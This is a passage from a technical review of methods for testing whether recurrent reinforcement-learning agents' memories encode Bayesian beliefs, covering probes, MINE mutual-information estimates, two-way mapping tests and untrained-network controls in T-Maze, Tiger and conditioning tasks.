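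The belief sets a ceiling on the probe's average score, because the memory state, and so anything a probe computes from it, is a function of the history. The probe falls short of that ceiling by the average divergence between its answer and the belief. If several histories with different beliefs lead to the same memory state, the probe's best answer is the average of those beliefs.

Hennig and colleagues report that the probes' log-likelihoods approached the ceiling on the same networks whose linear R² was 0.61 to 0.67. The memory therefore probably held part of the roughly one third of the variance that the linear readout missed, but in a form that readout couldn't recover. This can happen in the T-Maze when the memory has separate coordinates for position and layout. The layout coordinate can raise the sums for all "up" states, and the position coordinates can raise the sums for both layouts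 of a cell. Only the true state then gets a high total, and the softmax gives it nearly all the probability. A softmax can also read the belief from the Tiger count, because the log-odds of its probabilities are linear in the count.

The ceiling is valid only if the reference belief is correct. In another task from the same paper, rewards are either small or large throughout each block of five trials, and the size is chosen at random for each block. The researchers computed the belief about the block from the latest reward alone, ignoring the block length. At the start of a new block, this belief still assigns a probability near one to the previous block's reward size, when the correct probability is one half. A network that counted trials could do better than this ceiling, so the researchers left the first trial of each block out of the score. If a probe beats the reference belief by more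 than chance would explain, the belief may be wrong, or the test data may have leaked into the fit.

The classifier's score can be close to the ceiling even when the lost information matters. For the five equally frequent Tiger counts, the ceiling is a log loss of 0.362. A classifier reading the count reaches it, and one reading the side-only layer gets 0.381. Both pick the correct door 83% of the time. Each score depends on which state the environment was in, so detecting a difference of 0.019 takes many held-out steps. An experimenter who can compute the belief can reduce this noise by scoring each answer against all of b instead of the one sampled state.

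### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information doesn't depend on how the memory encodes the belief. It compares p(h, b), the joint distribution of memory states and beliefs at the same step, with p(h)p(b), the distribution that would hold if they were independent:

I(h; b) = KL(p(h, b) ‖ p(h)p(b))

Any relationship between memory and belief raises their mutual information, and a reversible change to the coordinates of either leaves it the same. For the Tiger count, memory and belief determine each other and take five equally frequent values, so it is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. For the side-only layer, it is 1.52 bits.

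In a trained network, h is a continuous vector and the experimenter only has samples, so the formula isn't directly usable. Lambrechts and colleagues estimate the mutual information with MINE (mutual information neural estimation), which trains a second network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. It relies on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which, writing z for a pair (h, b), p for the joint distribution and q for the independent one, is

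KL(p‖q) = max over T of { E_p[T(z)] − ln E_q[e^{T(z)}] }

The maximum is over functions T that give each pair a score. (Strictly it is a supremum, since there may be no T that reaches it.) Reweighting q by e^T and normalising gives a new distribution q_T, and the expression in braces equals KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖q_T). Every T therefore gives a lower bound, because KL(p‖q_T) is never negative. The bound is tight when q_T = p, which happens when T equals log(p/q) up to a constant.

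In practice, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect pairs (h, b) from the same time steps. These are samples from p.
2. Shuffle the beliefs among the pairs, so that each memory state gets a belief from a random step. These are samples from q.
3. Train a network for T by gradient ascent on the expression in braces, replacing the expectations with averages over the samples.
4. Report the value that the trained network reaches, divided by ln 2 to convert it into bits.

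With the Tiger count, one in five shuffled pairs matches by chance. If T scores pairs where memory and belief match as t and the rest as 0, the expression becomes t − ln(0.2e^t + 0.8) nats. This is 1.70 bits for t = 2 and 2.28 bits for t = 5, and it approaches 2.32 bits as t grows. An undertrained network therefore underestimates the mutual information, and a rising curve could partly reflect T being easier to train.

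In the Mountain Hike the belief is a set of particles, and the same set in a different order is the same belief. A network that took the particles as one long list would have to learn this from data. Lambrechts and colleagues instead use a Deep Set, a network design that ignores order:

T(h, S) = μ(h, ρ(Σ ψ(s)))

The same small network ψ transforms each particle s in the set S, and the sum combines the results. The function ρ then turns the total into a summary of the belief, and μ scores that summary together with the memory state. The order of the particles doesn't affect the sum. Working directly with the particles also saves the experimenter from estimating a smooth probability density from them. In this study the internal representation has just 16 numbers, and any information about the belief that it loses lowers the estimate.

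The estimator can be checked in the deterministic T-Maze, where the upper limit is known. The best agents reached 6.5 bits of a possible 6.67 at a corridor length of 50, and about 7.0 of 7.66 at length 100. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that the estimator's bound is tight, but the larger shortfall at length 100 could come from either the memory or the estimator. They expect the estimator to work equally well in other environments, but acknowledge that this would be hard to verify when the state space is large or continuous.

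The number of samples also matters, because the formula guarantees a lower bound only if the averages are exact. Lambrechts and colleagues train on 10,000 pairs. With 102 equally frequent states, about 98 of the shuffled pairs match by chance, which is enough to estimate the second term. If memory and belief shared 20 bits, only about one shuffled pair in a million would match, so the sample would most likely contain none. The network could then keep raising the scores of matching pairs without a penalty from the second term, and the estimate could exceed the true value.

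Mutual information also doesn't measure how the rest of the network could use what the memory contains. It counts every bit equally, which is why a useless memory of the position scored far higher than a useful memory of the layout in the earlier T-Maze calculation. It doesn't penalise a memory for holding more than the belief either, so a network that stored every observation in order would get the maximum score.

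For the Tiger example, the measures so far compare as follows.

| Score | Count from −2 to 2 | Leading side only |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe for the belief | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| R² of a linear probe for the log-odds | 1 | 0.90 |
| Correct door named by the state classifier | 83% | 83% |
| Log loss of the state classifier (0.362 is the best possible) | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| Mutual information with the belief, in bits | 2.32 | 1.52 |

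### The two-way mapping test

The two-way mapping test also detects what a memory holds beyond the belief. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. They treat an agent as a machine with a state, a rule for updating the state after each input, and a rule for producing an output. Machine A simulates machine B if there is a map φ from B's states to A's states such that mapping a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then mapping it, and mapped states produce the same outputs as the originals. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

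One of the machines here is the trained network, whose state is its memory. The other is a Bayes-optimal agent, whose state is the belief or something equivalent to it. In a bandit with two levers, for instance, this is the number of pulls and the number of payouts for each lever. Trained networks satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the test measures how far they are from doing so:

1. Run both machines on the same observations, actions and rewards, and record both states at each step.
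2. Fit one network φ that maps memory states to beliefs, and another network ψ that maps beliefs to memory states, minimising the squared error.
3. On other episodes, compute the state dissimilarity in each direction, which is the average of ‖φ(h) − b‖² for memory to belief and of ‖ψ(b) − h‖² for belief to memory.
4. Give the mapped states to the output rule of the machine they now belong to, and compare its outputs with the original machine's. The difference is the output dissimilarity, again one value per direction.

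The state dissimilarity from memory to belief is the error of a nonlinear probe that predicts the belief from memory. The test also measures the dissimilarity from belief to memory and compares the outputs.

A memory that stores the whole history passes the first direction, from memory to belief, and fails the second, from belief to memory. Suppose the Tiger agent has heard three growls, and its memory holds them in order as three numbers, 1 for left and −1 for right. The history determines the belief, so the map from memory to belief is easy. But the histories left-left-right, left-right-left and right-left-left all give a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and ψ can return only one memory state for that belief. The squared error is smallest if ψ returns the average of the three, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which isn't the memory state for any history. Averaged over all sequences of three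 growls, the squared error per coordinate is 0.34, compared with 1 for a map that ignored the belief. A memory that held only the sum of the three numbers would have zero error in both directions.

The lowest possible state dissimilarity from belief to memory is the variance that remains in the memory among histories with the same belief. From memory to belief, it is the variance that remains in the belief among histories with the same memory state. The side-only layer fails from memory to belief, with a mean squared error of 0.003. Its match from belief to memory is perfect because the belief determines which side leads.

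That error is small compared with the belief's variance of 0.137, but it is enough to cause a wrong action. The map sends leads of one and two to the same belief, 0.91, and the optimal policy takes a single action at that belief, so it is wrong for one of the two leads. Conversely, a large state error need not change the outputs. In the history example, if the agent's output layer only adds up the three numbers, the averaged memory gives the same total as the real memories, and the agent acts as before. A nonlinear output layer, however, could produce any output for a memory state that it never received in training.

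| Memory to belief | Belief to memory | What the memory holds |
|---|---|---|
| low error | low error | the belief and little else |
| low error | high error | the belief and other details of the history |
| high error | low error | only part of the belief |
| high error | high error | part of the belief and other details of the history |

Mikulik and colleagues tested recurrent agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with episodes of 20 steps. The trained agents behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agents. Both dissimilarities were low when mapping from memory to the optimal agent's state, but the output dissimilarity was not always negligible when mapping in the reverse direction. The researchers suspect the agents' memories kept more information than they needed. For a coin with an unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same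 evidence, but nothing in training makes the network assign them the same memory state.

Squared error in memory depends on the scale of each coordinate, so Mikulik and colleagues first project the memory onto its directions of greatest variance and rescale them to equal variance. They keep as many directions as the optimal agent's state has dimensions, which would be one for the Tiger task. If a network's activity on that task varied mostly with elapsed time, the projection could discard the belief before they fit any map.

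In the bandits, where several policies can be optimal, they compare total rewards instead of action probabilities. They average the difference over all episodes before taking its absolute value, so an agent that earns more than the optimal one in half the episodes and less by the same amount in the rest counts as identical to it.

The choice of episodes also affects the test. Mikulik and colleagues let the trained agent generate the bandit histories. Kuo and colleagues, who apply the test to a wider range of tasks, generate them with the Bayes-optimal agent and consider this the stricter condition. Their choice tests the network in the situations that good play leads to. But in the Tiger task, optimal play produces only a few different beliefs, so ψ has to match only a few points, and the test gives little evidence about the beliefs in between.

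### Probe size, held-out episodes and blocked gradients

Published studies use probes of different sizes. Hennig and colleagues use linear regression to avoid overstating how much a memory resembles the belief. A linear probe that predicts one belief entry from a memory of 256 units has 257 weights. Kuo and colleagues use mapping networks with hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 units, which would have about 33,000 weights for the same prediction.

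When a small probe fails, the memory may still contain the information in a form that the probe can't decode, as in the T-Maze. A large probe may succeed by computing the belief itself, since a large enough probe can apply Bayes' rule to a memory that contains the whole history. This is also why untrained networks can get good scores. In some tasks, even a linear probe can compute the belief. In the previous example with three ordered Tiger growls, the network has only recorded the growls, and the probe gets the exact log-odds by adding up the coordinates and multiplying by 1.73.

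Reporting how the score changes with probe size is therefore more informative than defending a single size. If a linear probe gets close to the ceiling, the rest of the network can probably read the belief easily too. If only a large probe does, the belief is recoverable, but there is less reason to think the agent's output layer recovers it.

The probe also needs separate episodes for fitting and scoring. Neighbouring time steps in an episode have similar memory states and similar beliefs, so if steps are split at random, a large probe can score well on a test step by memorising its neighbours. MINE needs separate episodes too, because its network could otherwise memorise which pairs belong together. Hennig and colleagues use two separate sessions of 1,000 trials. They also add random noise to each unit, with a standard deviation 5% of the unit's own, because the network's responses are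 deterministic and a regression could otherwise exploit differences too small to be of any use to the agent. Other noise levels didn't change their main conclusions.

If the experimenter doesn't block the probe's gradients, fitting the probe also changes the memory to suit it, and a high score no longer measures what reinforcement learning produced. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest doing this on purpose in future work, by backpropagating the MINE objective through the recurrent network so that it learns to hold more information about the belief. Checking the result would then require a separate probe, because the MINE estimate would be part of the training.

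### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can a weighted sum of the memory coordinates give the belief? | Linear regression, held-out R² | A low score may reflect only the form of the encoding |
| Do decoded probabilities have the right degree of confidence? | State classifier, log-likelihood against the belief's ceiling | Small gaps can hide errors that matter for action |
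| How much information about the belief does the memory contain, in any form? | Mutual information, estimated with MINE | Counts useless bits, and is unreliable when the true value is high |
| Does the memory hold more than the belief? | Two-way test, state dissimilarity from belief to memory | Depends on the scale of the memory and on the choice of episodes |
| Would the agent behave the same if its memory were rebuilt from the belief? | Two-way test, output dissimilarity from belief to memory | Equal rewards can hide different actions |

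## Checking the result against untrained and very small networks

In a recurrent network with random weights, the response to each input takes several steps to fade. Its memory therefore depends on past inputs even before training, and a probe may decode part of the belief from it. To find out how much, Hennig and colleagues probed the same networks before and after training. They also varied the number of units and measured how long the memory retained each input.

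### Networks that predict reward but do not act

The two conditioning tasks, in which a reward follows an odour, come from experiments with mice. Each time step stands for 200 milliseconds. After a reward, no odour can come for ten steps, and then one comes with probability 1/8 at each step. Of the 25 environment states, 14 count the steps since the odour and 11 count the steps spent waiting for the next one. The environment can stay in the last of these 11 for any number of steps. In Task 1 every odour leads to a reward, and in Task 2 one trial in ten has no reward.

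At each step the network receives two numbers, one for odour and one for reward, and outputs an estimate V of discounted future reward, which is a weighted sum of its memory coordinates. Training reduces the square of the value error

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

with γ = 0.93. For comparison, a "belief model" applies the same learning rule to the exact belief instead of the memory state.

Neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal something like δ. In the mice, later rewards produced smaller dopamine responses in Task 1 and larger ones in Task 2. The belief explains both patterns. In Task 1, the reward is certain to come, so after a long wait it must be close, and its arrival causes little surprise. In Task 2, the probability that a reward is still to come falls from 0.90 at the odour to 0.39 after 13 steps without one, so a late reward is more surprising. The trained networks reproduced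 both patterns, and their value errors were almost the same as the belief model's, although their training made no reference to the belief.

The networks choose no actions, so the sequence of odours and rewards doesn't depend on them, and the trained and untrained versions can receive identical histories. The lack of actions also limits what the experiment shows. Without them, the value of a belief is the average of the state values weighted by the belief, V = Σₛ V(s) b(s), so a memory that encodes the belief linearly already solves the training problem. When an agent chooses actions, value is not in general linear in the belief. In the Tiger task, for example, the best expected return has a kink wherever the best action changes. The study also can't show whether an agent would use the decoded belief to choose actions. Hennig and colleagues add that an acting agent might explore only part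 of the environment, and so learn little about the states it rarely visits.

### The score before training

A linear probe explained 38% of the variance of the belief in Task 1 and 41% in Task 2 before training, and 61% and 67% after training. The untrained network, with random weights, therefore reached about three fifths of the trained score. Training closed 37% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score in Task 1, and 44% in Task 2.

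The preprint of the same paper has higher scores throughout. There, Hennig and colleagues added noise of 1% of each unit's standard deviation before fitting the probe, compared with 5% in the published version.

| Networks | Noise | R² in Task 1 | R² in Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 5% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Untrained | 5% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Trained | 1% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Untrained | 1% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

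The difference in R² between trained and untrained networks is 0.22 to 0.26 in every case, but the scores vary by almost 0.1 between versions. An untrained network with less noise scores about halfway between an untrained and a trained network with more noise. This makes R² values from different studies hard to compare unless each study also gives its untrained score.

The improvement is still informative because a network could have learned the value, a single number per step, while losing most of what a probe needs to recover the 25-entry belief. Instead, the memory became more informative about all the states together. The state classifier gave the same ranking, with a much lower log-likelihood for the untrained networks than for the trained ones.

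### Why random weights carry the belief

Reservoir computing is a branch of machine learning that deliberately uses random recurrent networks. Jaeger (2002), in *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks*, describes the basic method. The designer sets the recurrent and input weights at random and never changes them, runs the network on the input, and fits only the output weights by linear regression. The network must have the echo state property, which means that two copies started from different memory states converge if they receive the same inputs, so the memory comes to depend only on the input history.

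Suppose an odour sets two units to 1, and their activity is then multiplied at each step by 0.5 in the first unit and 0.9 in the second. Each unit's activity only decays, but the second minus the first rises from 0 at the odour to 0.40 after one step and a peak of 0.60 after three, then falls to 0.35 after ten. With many units decaying at different rates, weighted sums can peak at many different delays. In Tasks 1 and 2, the belief depends only on which event came last and how long ago, so a linear probe can approximate it from these decaying responses.

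Larger networks give the readout more responses to combine. Jaeger trained the output weights to imitate a system whose output depends on its last ten inputs and outputs. The test error, as a fraction of the target's variance, was 0.31 with 20 units, 0.084 with 50, 0.032 with 100 and 0.0098 with 400. The larger networks generally had more training data too, and the readout also used the squares of the units' activities. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) shows that echo state networks can approximate any function of the input sequence in which the influence of old inputs fades. According to *Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems* (2020), one can draw the random weights without knowing the target function. *Using Echo State Networks to Approximate Value Functions for Control* (Hart, Olding and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to value functions in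 partially observable tasks. If a linear readout can recover the value or the belief from a large enough random network, a good probe score alone can't show that training produced the representation.

How strong a baseline a random network provides depends on how quickly its activity fades. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) set all memory coordinates of untrained GRUs and LSTMs (another common type of recurrent network) to 1 and then fed in zeros. Without bias terms (the constants added to each unit's input), the memory was close to zero within five steps, because the gates that control how much of the old memory to keep start at about one half.

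Hennig and colleagues varied this fading directly. They froze random GRUs, set the biases to zero, scaled the recurrent weights by a factor called the gain, and trained only the output weights. By a rough calculation, when there is no input and the memory is close to zero, the gates are at one half and the slowest-fading pattern of activity keeps at most a fraction 0.5 + g/4 of its size per step, where g is the gain. At a gain of 0.9 this fraction is 0.725, so about 1% of an odour's trace is left after 14 steps, the longest possible delay before a reward. At 1.9 it is 0.975, and about 70% is left. At 2 it reaches 1, which agrees with the preprint, where activity never died away at gains above 2.

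Over a range of gains, the frozen networks estimated value nearly as well as the fully trained ones and reproduced the dopamine patterns. The probes could also read the belief and the environment state from them. The best gain was about 1.9. The untrained networks in the table above started from the software's default weights, which for 50 units roughly match a gain of 0.6, so a random network with a better gain may score higher than their 0.38 and 0.41.

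Random networks are a weaker baseline when the task needs a longer memory. In a T-Maze with a 50-step corridor, a frozen GRU with a gain of 0.9 would retain about a ten-millionth of the sign's trace at the junction, and any added noise would mask it.

### A stricter untrained control

A later study, *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues, 2025), found larger differences between trained and untrained networks. The networks had 5 to 40 units and used learning rules that a brain could plausibly implement. A reward came three steps after a cue, and the next cue came four to seven steps after the reward. In the control networks, the recurrent weights stayed random and only the output weights changed. Across 100 simulations per condition, the trained networks had smaller value errors at every network size.

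Tsurumi and colleagues trained continuously across trials, without resetting the memory. They suggest that the untrained networks did worse because their activity at each cue still depended on the previous trial, so the same cue led to a different memory state each time. The readout then had to learn to treat all these states alike. Hennig and colleagues also ran many trials in a row, but they computed the best output weights for each network in closed form, which removes much of this difficulty. How well a random network performs can therefore depend on how its readout is fitted.

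In a variant from the same study where the units' activity could not be negative, training made the weights negative on average, which may have prevented excessive activity. A new random network lacks this property, so part of its disadvantage could come from the overall distribution of its weights rather than from how they connect particular units. To control for this, Tsurumi and colleagues shuffled the weights of trained networks. The shuffled networks did somewhat better than the new random ones but still worse than the trained ones at every size. This comparison used value errors, not decodable beliefs, but an experimenter could also fit a probe to a shuffled network as a control.

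### Two units are enough to estimate value

Hennig and colleagues then trained networks with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units on Task 2, again with 12 networks per size. Two units were enough to match the belief model's value errors. The researchers measured this match only when a reward arrived, and report that this simplification did not affect the results. Linear regression and the state classifier both decoded the belief better as network size increased.

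Part of this rise in R² comes from the measure itself. Weighted sums of two coordinates can vary in only two directions, while the belief varies in 24 (its 25 entries always add up to 1). However well a network with H units has learned the task, its score can't exceed the share of the belief's variance that lies in the belief's H largest principal components, the independent directions along which it varies most. With the probabilities of Task 2, this limit is about 0.31 for two units, 0.44 for five, 0.66 for ten and more than 0.95 for twenty.

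The limit applies to what a linear probe can recover, and two numbers could in principle hold much more. They could store which event came last and how long ago, which determines the whole belief in this task. The state classifier doesn't have the same limit, because a softmax can separate many states that lie along a single line. But if a small network packs 25 states close together, the 5% noise makes neighbouring states easy to confuse, so the small networks' low classifier scores may reflect crowding as well as missing information. A nonlinear probe with less noise could help distinguish the two explanations.

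The untrained networks also improved with size on most measures, including the match to the belief model's value errors, as the theory of echo state networks predicts. A large network may therefore get a high probe score partly because it started with many varied responses to its inputs and nothing in training pushed it to lose them. This would explain why a belief that isn't needed for estimating value becomes easier to decode as the network grows. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that a small network can estimate value accurately and still get a low probe score.

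### How long the memory lasts

The probes so far compare memory and belief one step at a time. A belief also changes in a characteristic way between observations, and Hennig and colleagues tested whether the memory changes similarly. They began with fixed points, which are memory states or beliefs that stay the same as long as nothing happens.

Once the minimum wait after a reward is over, an odour is equally likely at every step. Another step without one gives no new information about the state, so the belief does not change and is a fixed point in both tasks. In Task 2, if 14 steps pass after an odour without a reward, the trial must be unrewarded, and the belief moves entirely to the wait for the next odour. In Task 1, 14 steps never pass after an odour without a reward, so the belief at that point is undefined and a network may do anything.

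To find the fixed points, the researchers started each network from 20 memory states taken from the test data, fed it zeros until its memory stopped changing, and merged nearly identical end points. Of the 24 networks, 22 had a single fixed point, which corresponded to the wait for an odour. The other two, both trained on Task 1, had a second fixed point for the wait after an odour, which the Task 1 belief also allows.

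They measured how long the memory retained each event. They put a network at its fixed point, gave it one odour, and counted the steps until the squared distance from the fixed point fell below 0.001. They call this count the odour memory and define the reward memory the same way. For the belief, the odour memory in Task 2 is about 15 steps and the reward memory is about 10, which is the minimum wait before the next odour.

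In the preprint, the mean odour memory was 49 steps for networks trained on Task 2 and 310 for those trained on Task 1, and every Task 1 network had a longer odour memory than any Task 2 network. This is consistent with the beliefs, because returning to the resting state after a missing reward is useful only in Task 2. But 49 steps is more than three times as long as the belief takes to return to rest. The threshold is strict, so a faint trace that hardly affects the output still counts as memory, and the absolute numbers are less informative than the comparison between tasks.

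For this reason the published paper summarises each network by its odour memory minus its reward memory, which should be positive. It was positive for every trained network of 50 units in both tasks. The random networks with a gain of 1.9 took around 200 steps to return after either event, so their average difference was zero. In a frozen random network, the recurrent weights largely determine how long a response lasts, whatever caused it. In the size experiment, the difference was positive for trained networks at every size from 2 to 100 units, and never for untrained ones. It separated trained from untrained networks more reliably than any probe score did.

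The two-unit networks also pass this test, although the probes recover little of the belief from them. The sign of the difference is therefore evidence that training adapted the memory to the task's timing, but not that the memory holds a belief, since a network that tracked only the value would also need to follow the 14 steps after an odour. A stricter test would compare the memory's whole trajectory after each event with the belief's. The idea behind the two-way mapping test is closer to this, because it also covers how the memory and the belief are updated.

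### Hidden reward blocks

Timing is the main uncertainty in Tasks 1 and 2. In the task with blocks of small and large rewards, the network also has to infer a hidden condition that lasts across trials. Rewards of size 1 or 10 come 9 to 11 steps after each odour. The belief has 44 entries, 22 for the timing within each kind of block.

The 12 networks that Hennig and colleagues trained on this task had nearly the same value errors as the belief model, and both probes did better on them than on untrained networks. The researchers also tested the networks on blocks with rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which never occurred in training. In mice, the dopamine response to such rewards doesn't change in proportion to their size, and the networks showed the same kind of nonlinear pattern as the belief model.

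Here the belief has two fixed points, one for the wait between trials in each kind of block. The memory of an example network also settled in two separate places, one late in each kind of block. But when the researchers left the network without input for long enough, its memory drifted from the large-reward location to the small-reward one, so it had only one true fixed point. The two locations remained distinct for at least 65 steps, the longest wait in the training data.

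A strict count of fixed points would classify this network as different from the belief, although the difference has no effect for waits within the training range. An experimenter who tests how long a memory lasts should therefore also report the durations that occur in training, and treat results at longer durations as extrapolation.

### Applying the controls to an agent that acts

*Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a study of neural models of spoken language, also uses untrained networks to see what training changes. The comparison needs adjusting for reinforcement learning, because what the agent observes depends on its actions.

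1. **Use the same histories.** Save a copy of the network before training and feed it the histories that the trained agent generated. Otherwise the difference in scores would partly reflect where the two agents went. The probe for the untrained network should have the same design, noise level and training episodes as the other, but its own fitted weights.
2. **Try more than one random network.** Default initial weights may fade too quickly to be a fair baseline. Several gains, and a copy of the trained network with shuffled weights, show how much of the score comes from random responses of a suitable duration or from the overall distribution of the weights.
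3. **Vary the size.** Train several networks at each size, including sizes below the number of dimensions of the belief, and compare each linear score with the highest possible score for that size.
4. **Follow the memory over time.** Give the network an informative observation followed by uninformative ones, and compare how the memory and the reference belief change.

In the deterministic T-Maze, for instance, the experimenter can run the network through the same corridor once after an "up" sign and once after a "down" sign, and measure the distance between the two memory states at every step. The belief keeps the two layouts fully separate until the junction. In a random network whose activity fades, the distance shrinks towards zero. In a trained network that turns correctly, some difference must remain at the last cell. Plotting the distance shows whether it stays stable or has almost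 disappeared by the end of the longest corridor used in training.

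## Probing agents trained on reward alone

The networks in the conditioning experiments estimated reward but chose no actions. An agent that acts also produces its own training data, so a poor memory can keep it away from the rewards that would improve it. Lambrechts and colleagues tested what such agents learn to remember in the T-Maze and the Mountain Hike by comparing their memory with the full belief. Most other studies of reward-only agents decode only the true state, which is a weaker result when the agent should be uncertain.

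### Recurrent Q-learning with five kinds of memory

At each step, a single linear layer turns the network's memory state into one value per action, Q(η, a), which estimates the best expected return after history η and action a. The network has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. Play an episode. At each step, take the action with the highest estimated value with probability 0.8, and otherwise a random action.
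2. Add the steps of the episode to a buffer that holds the latest 8,192 steps.
3. Draw 32 steps from the buffer, each with its history, and compute the target y = r + γ max Q_old(η′, a′) for each one. Here r is the reward, η′ is the history one step later, the maximum is over the next action a′, and Q_old is an older copy of the network, refreshed every 10 episodes.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce (y − Q(η, a))², then repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten adjustments.

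In the T-Maze, a uniformly random agent would drift back and forth near the start and rarely see the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore weighted the random actions, choosing "right" half the time and each of the other three moves a sixth of the time. This moves the agent a third of a cell to the right per step on average, so they allowed 150 steps for a corridor of length 50.

This loss penalises some kinds of forgetting more than others. If the memory no longer contains the sign when the agent reaches the T-Maze junction, the best estimate for either turn is 1.95, while the true values are 4 and −0.1. The squared error is 4.2 on that step, or 0.08 averaged over the 51 steps of an optimal episode. A memory that merges neighbouring corridor cells in pairs misses each value by about 1%, which is a squared error of roughly 0.0006. Both memories have lost about one bit, but losing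 the sign increases the loss more than a hundred times as much.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained five types of recurrent cell, which differ in the gates that control how much of the old memory a unit keeps. The LSTM and GRU are common, and the MGU (minimal gated unit) is a simpler relative of the GRU. In the BRC (bistable recurrent cell) and its variant the nBRC, a unit can settle at either of two values and stay there, which is meant to make memories last. The researchers trained each type four times per task. Throughout training, they measured the policy's return without random actions and used MINE to estimate the mutual information between the memory state and the reference belief.

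The study therefore computes the posterior exactly in the T-Mazes and approximates it with particles in the Mountain Hikes. But it never reconstructs the posterior as a list of probabilities, so we can't tell from a result of 4 bits which beliefs a probe could recover or how accurately.

### Information and return, task by task

In the deterministic T-Maze of length 50, return and mutual information both rose during training. The nBRC and BRC were ahead on both measures, and the LSTM was behind. The best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits of mutual information, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

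That threshold is far above the 1.28 bits that a perfect policy needs in this maze, so it probably reflects what Q-learning trains the network to estimate. If a memory has 5 bits and one is for the layout, the other 4 can sort the 51 positions into 16 groups of about three cells. The true values within such a group differ by at most 4%, so a network can estimate values well with that much information. Five bits were necessary for the maximal return in these runs, but they can't be sufficient in general, because all 5 could be about the position and none about the layout.

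At length 100, both the GRU and the LSTM struggled. After about 2,000 episodes, the MGU overtook the BRC in both average return and mutual information. The lowest mutual information among the optimal policies was again about 5 bits, out of a possible 7.66.

These two mazes can't show whether a memory holds degrees of confidence, because the agent is always certain of its state. In the stochastic T-Maze, where the agent is unsure of its position, the best policies' memories held at least 4.5 bits of information about the belief. In the Mountain Hike, the best policies had returns of around −20, and their memories held clearly more information on average than the rest. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the return rose sharply as the information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. The maximum possible information isn't known for either hike, so 4.5 bits could be most of what the belief contains or a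 small part of it.

The BRC was among the best cells in the T-Mazes of length 50, where the agent has to remember one bit for a long time. It was among the worst in the Varying Mountain Hike, where the agent has to work out its orientation from many noisy readings. Its mutual information was high in the T-Mazes and low in the Mountain Hike, which makes the link between information and return more convincing than if one cell had been better at everything.

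Lambrechts and colleagues summarise this link with two correlation coefficients. Pearson's measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. The table gives each coefficient for all cell types together, then the lowest and highest values for a single cell type.

| Task | Pearson, all cells | Pearson, single cells | Spearman, all cells | Spearman, single cells |
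|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.59 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.23 to 0.69 |

Every coefficient for a single cell is positive, but some are weak. The lowest, 0.14, is the GRU's rank correlation in the Mountain Hike, so knowing which of two measurements had more information barely helps predict which had the higher return.

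The two coefficients can also differ greatly for the same cell. In the T-Maze of length 50, the nBRC has the highest Pearson coefficient (0.93) and the lowest Spearman coefficient (0.40). This would happen if the nBRC learned the task early and then stayed close to the maximal return. Suppose one of ten measurements comes from early in training, with low information and low return, and in the nine later ones information and return vary slightly and independently of each other. The early point puts the Pearson coefficient close to 1, but the Spearman coefficient is only 0.27 on average because the ranks of the other nine are random.

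In the Varying Mountain Hike, the rank correlation for all cells together (0.62) is higher than for any single cell type except the LSTM, with the GRU, BRC, nBRC and MGU ranging from 0.23 to 0.44. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between cell types. The coefficients also pool measurements from early and late in training, and both quantities rise over training, which limits what the correlations can show about cause.

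### Variables that never affect the reward

If reward alone shapes the memory, training should not preserve information irrelevant to reward. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by adding one or four of the randomly wandering variables described earlier to the T-Maze of length 50 and the Mountain Hike.

With the GRU, information about the task rose along with the return in both environments, while information about the irrelevant variables fell. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. The loss can explain the continued rise, because the value estimates still have small errors even when every action is correct, and training keeps changing the memory to reduce them.

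The memory probably held some information about the irrelevant variables before training because the belief about them is easy to approximate. In the long run, the mean of the exact belief moves 62% of the way from its old value towards each new reading. It is therefore a weighted average of the readings, in which the weight shrinks by 62% with each step back in time and the last three readings have 94% of the total. A random recurrent network whose activity fades within a few steps holds something close to this average without any training.

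Shorter episodes alone could explain some of the fall in the estimate. A variable that wanders at random gets further from its starting point as time passes, so there is more to know about it in a long episode. An untrained agent may use all 150 steps of a T-Maze episode, while an optimal one takes about 50. The typical distance after 150 steps is 1.7 times the distance after 50, which adds about 0.8 bits per variable. But episode length can't explain the part of the fall that came after the policy became optimal, because episodes had stopped getting shorter by then.

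The result held for all five cells in the Mountain Hike, although agents took longer to reach the best policy when there were more irrelevant variables. The BRC was an exception in the T-Maze, where its information about the irrelevant variables did not fall even when there was only one. With four irrelevant variables, neither the BRC nor the LSTM came close to the optimal return, and the BRC's information about the maze did not rise at all. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that the BRC may have performed poorly because it could not keep the relevant information and drop the rest.

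### Random play and the missing untrained network

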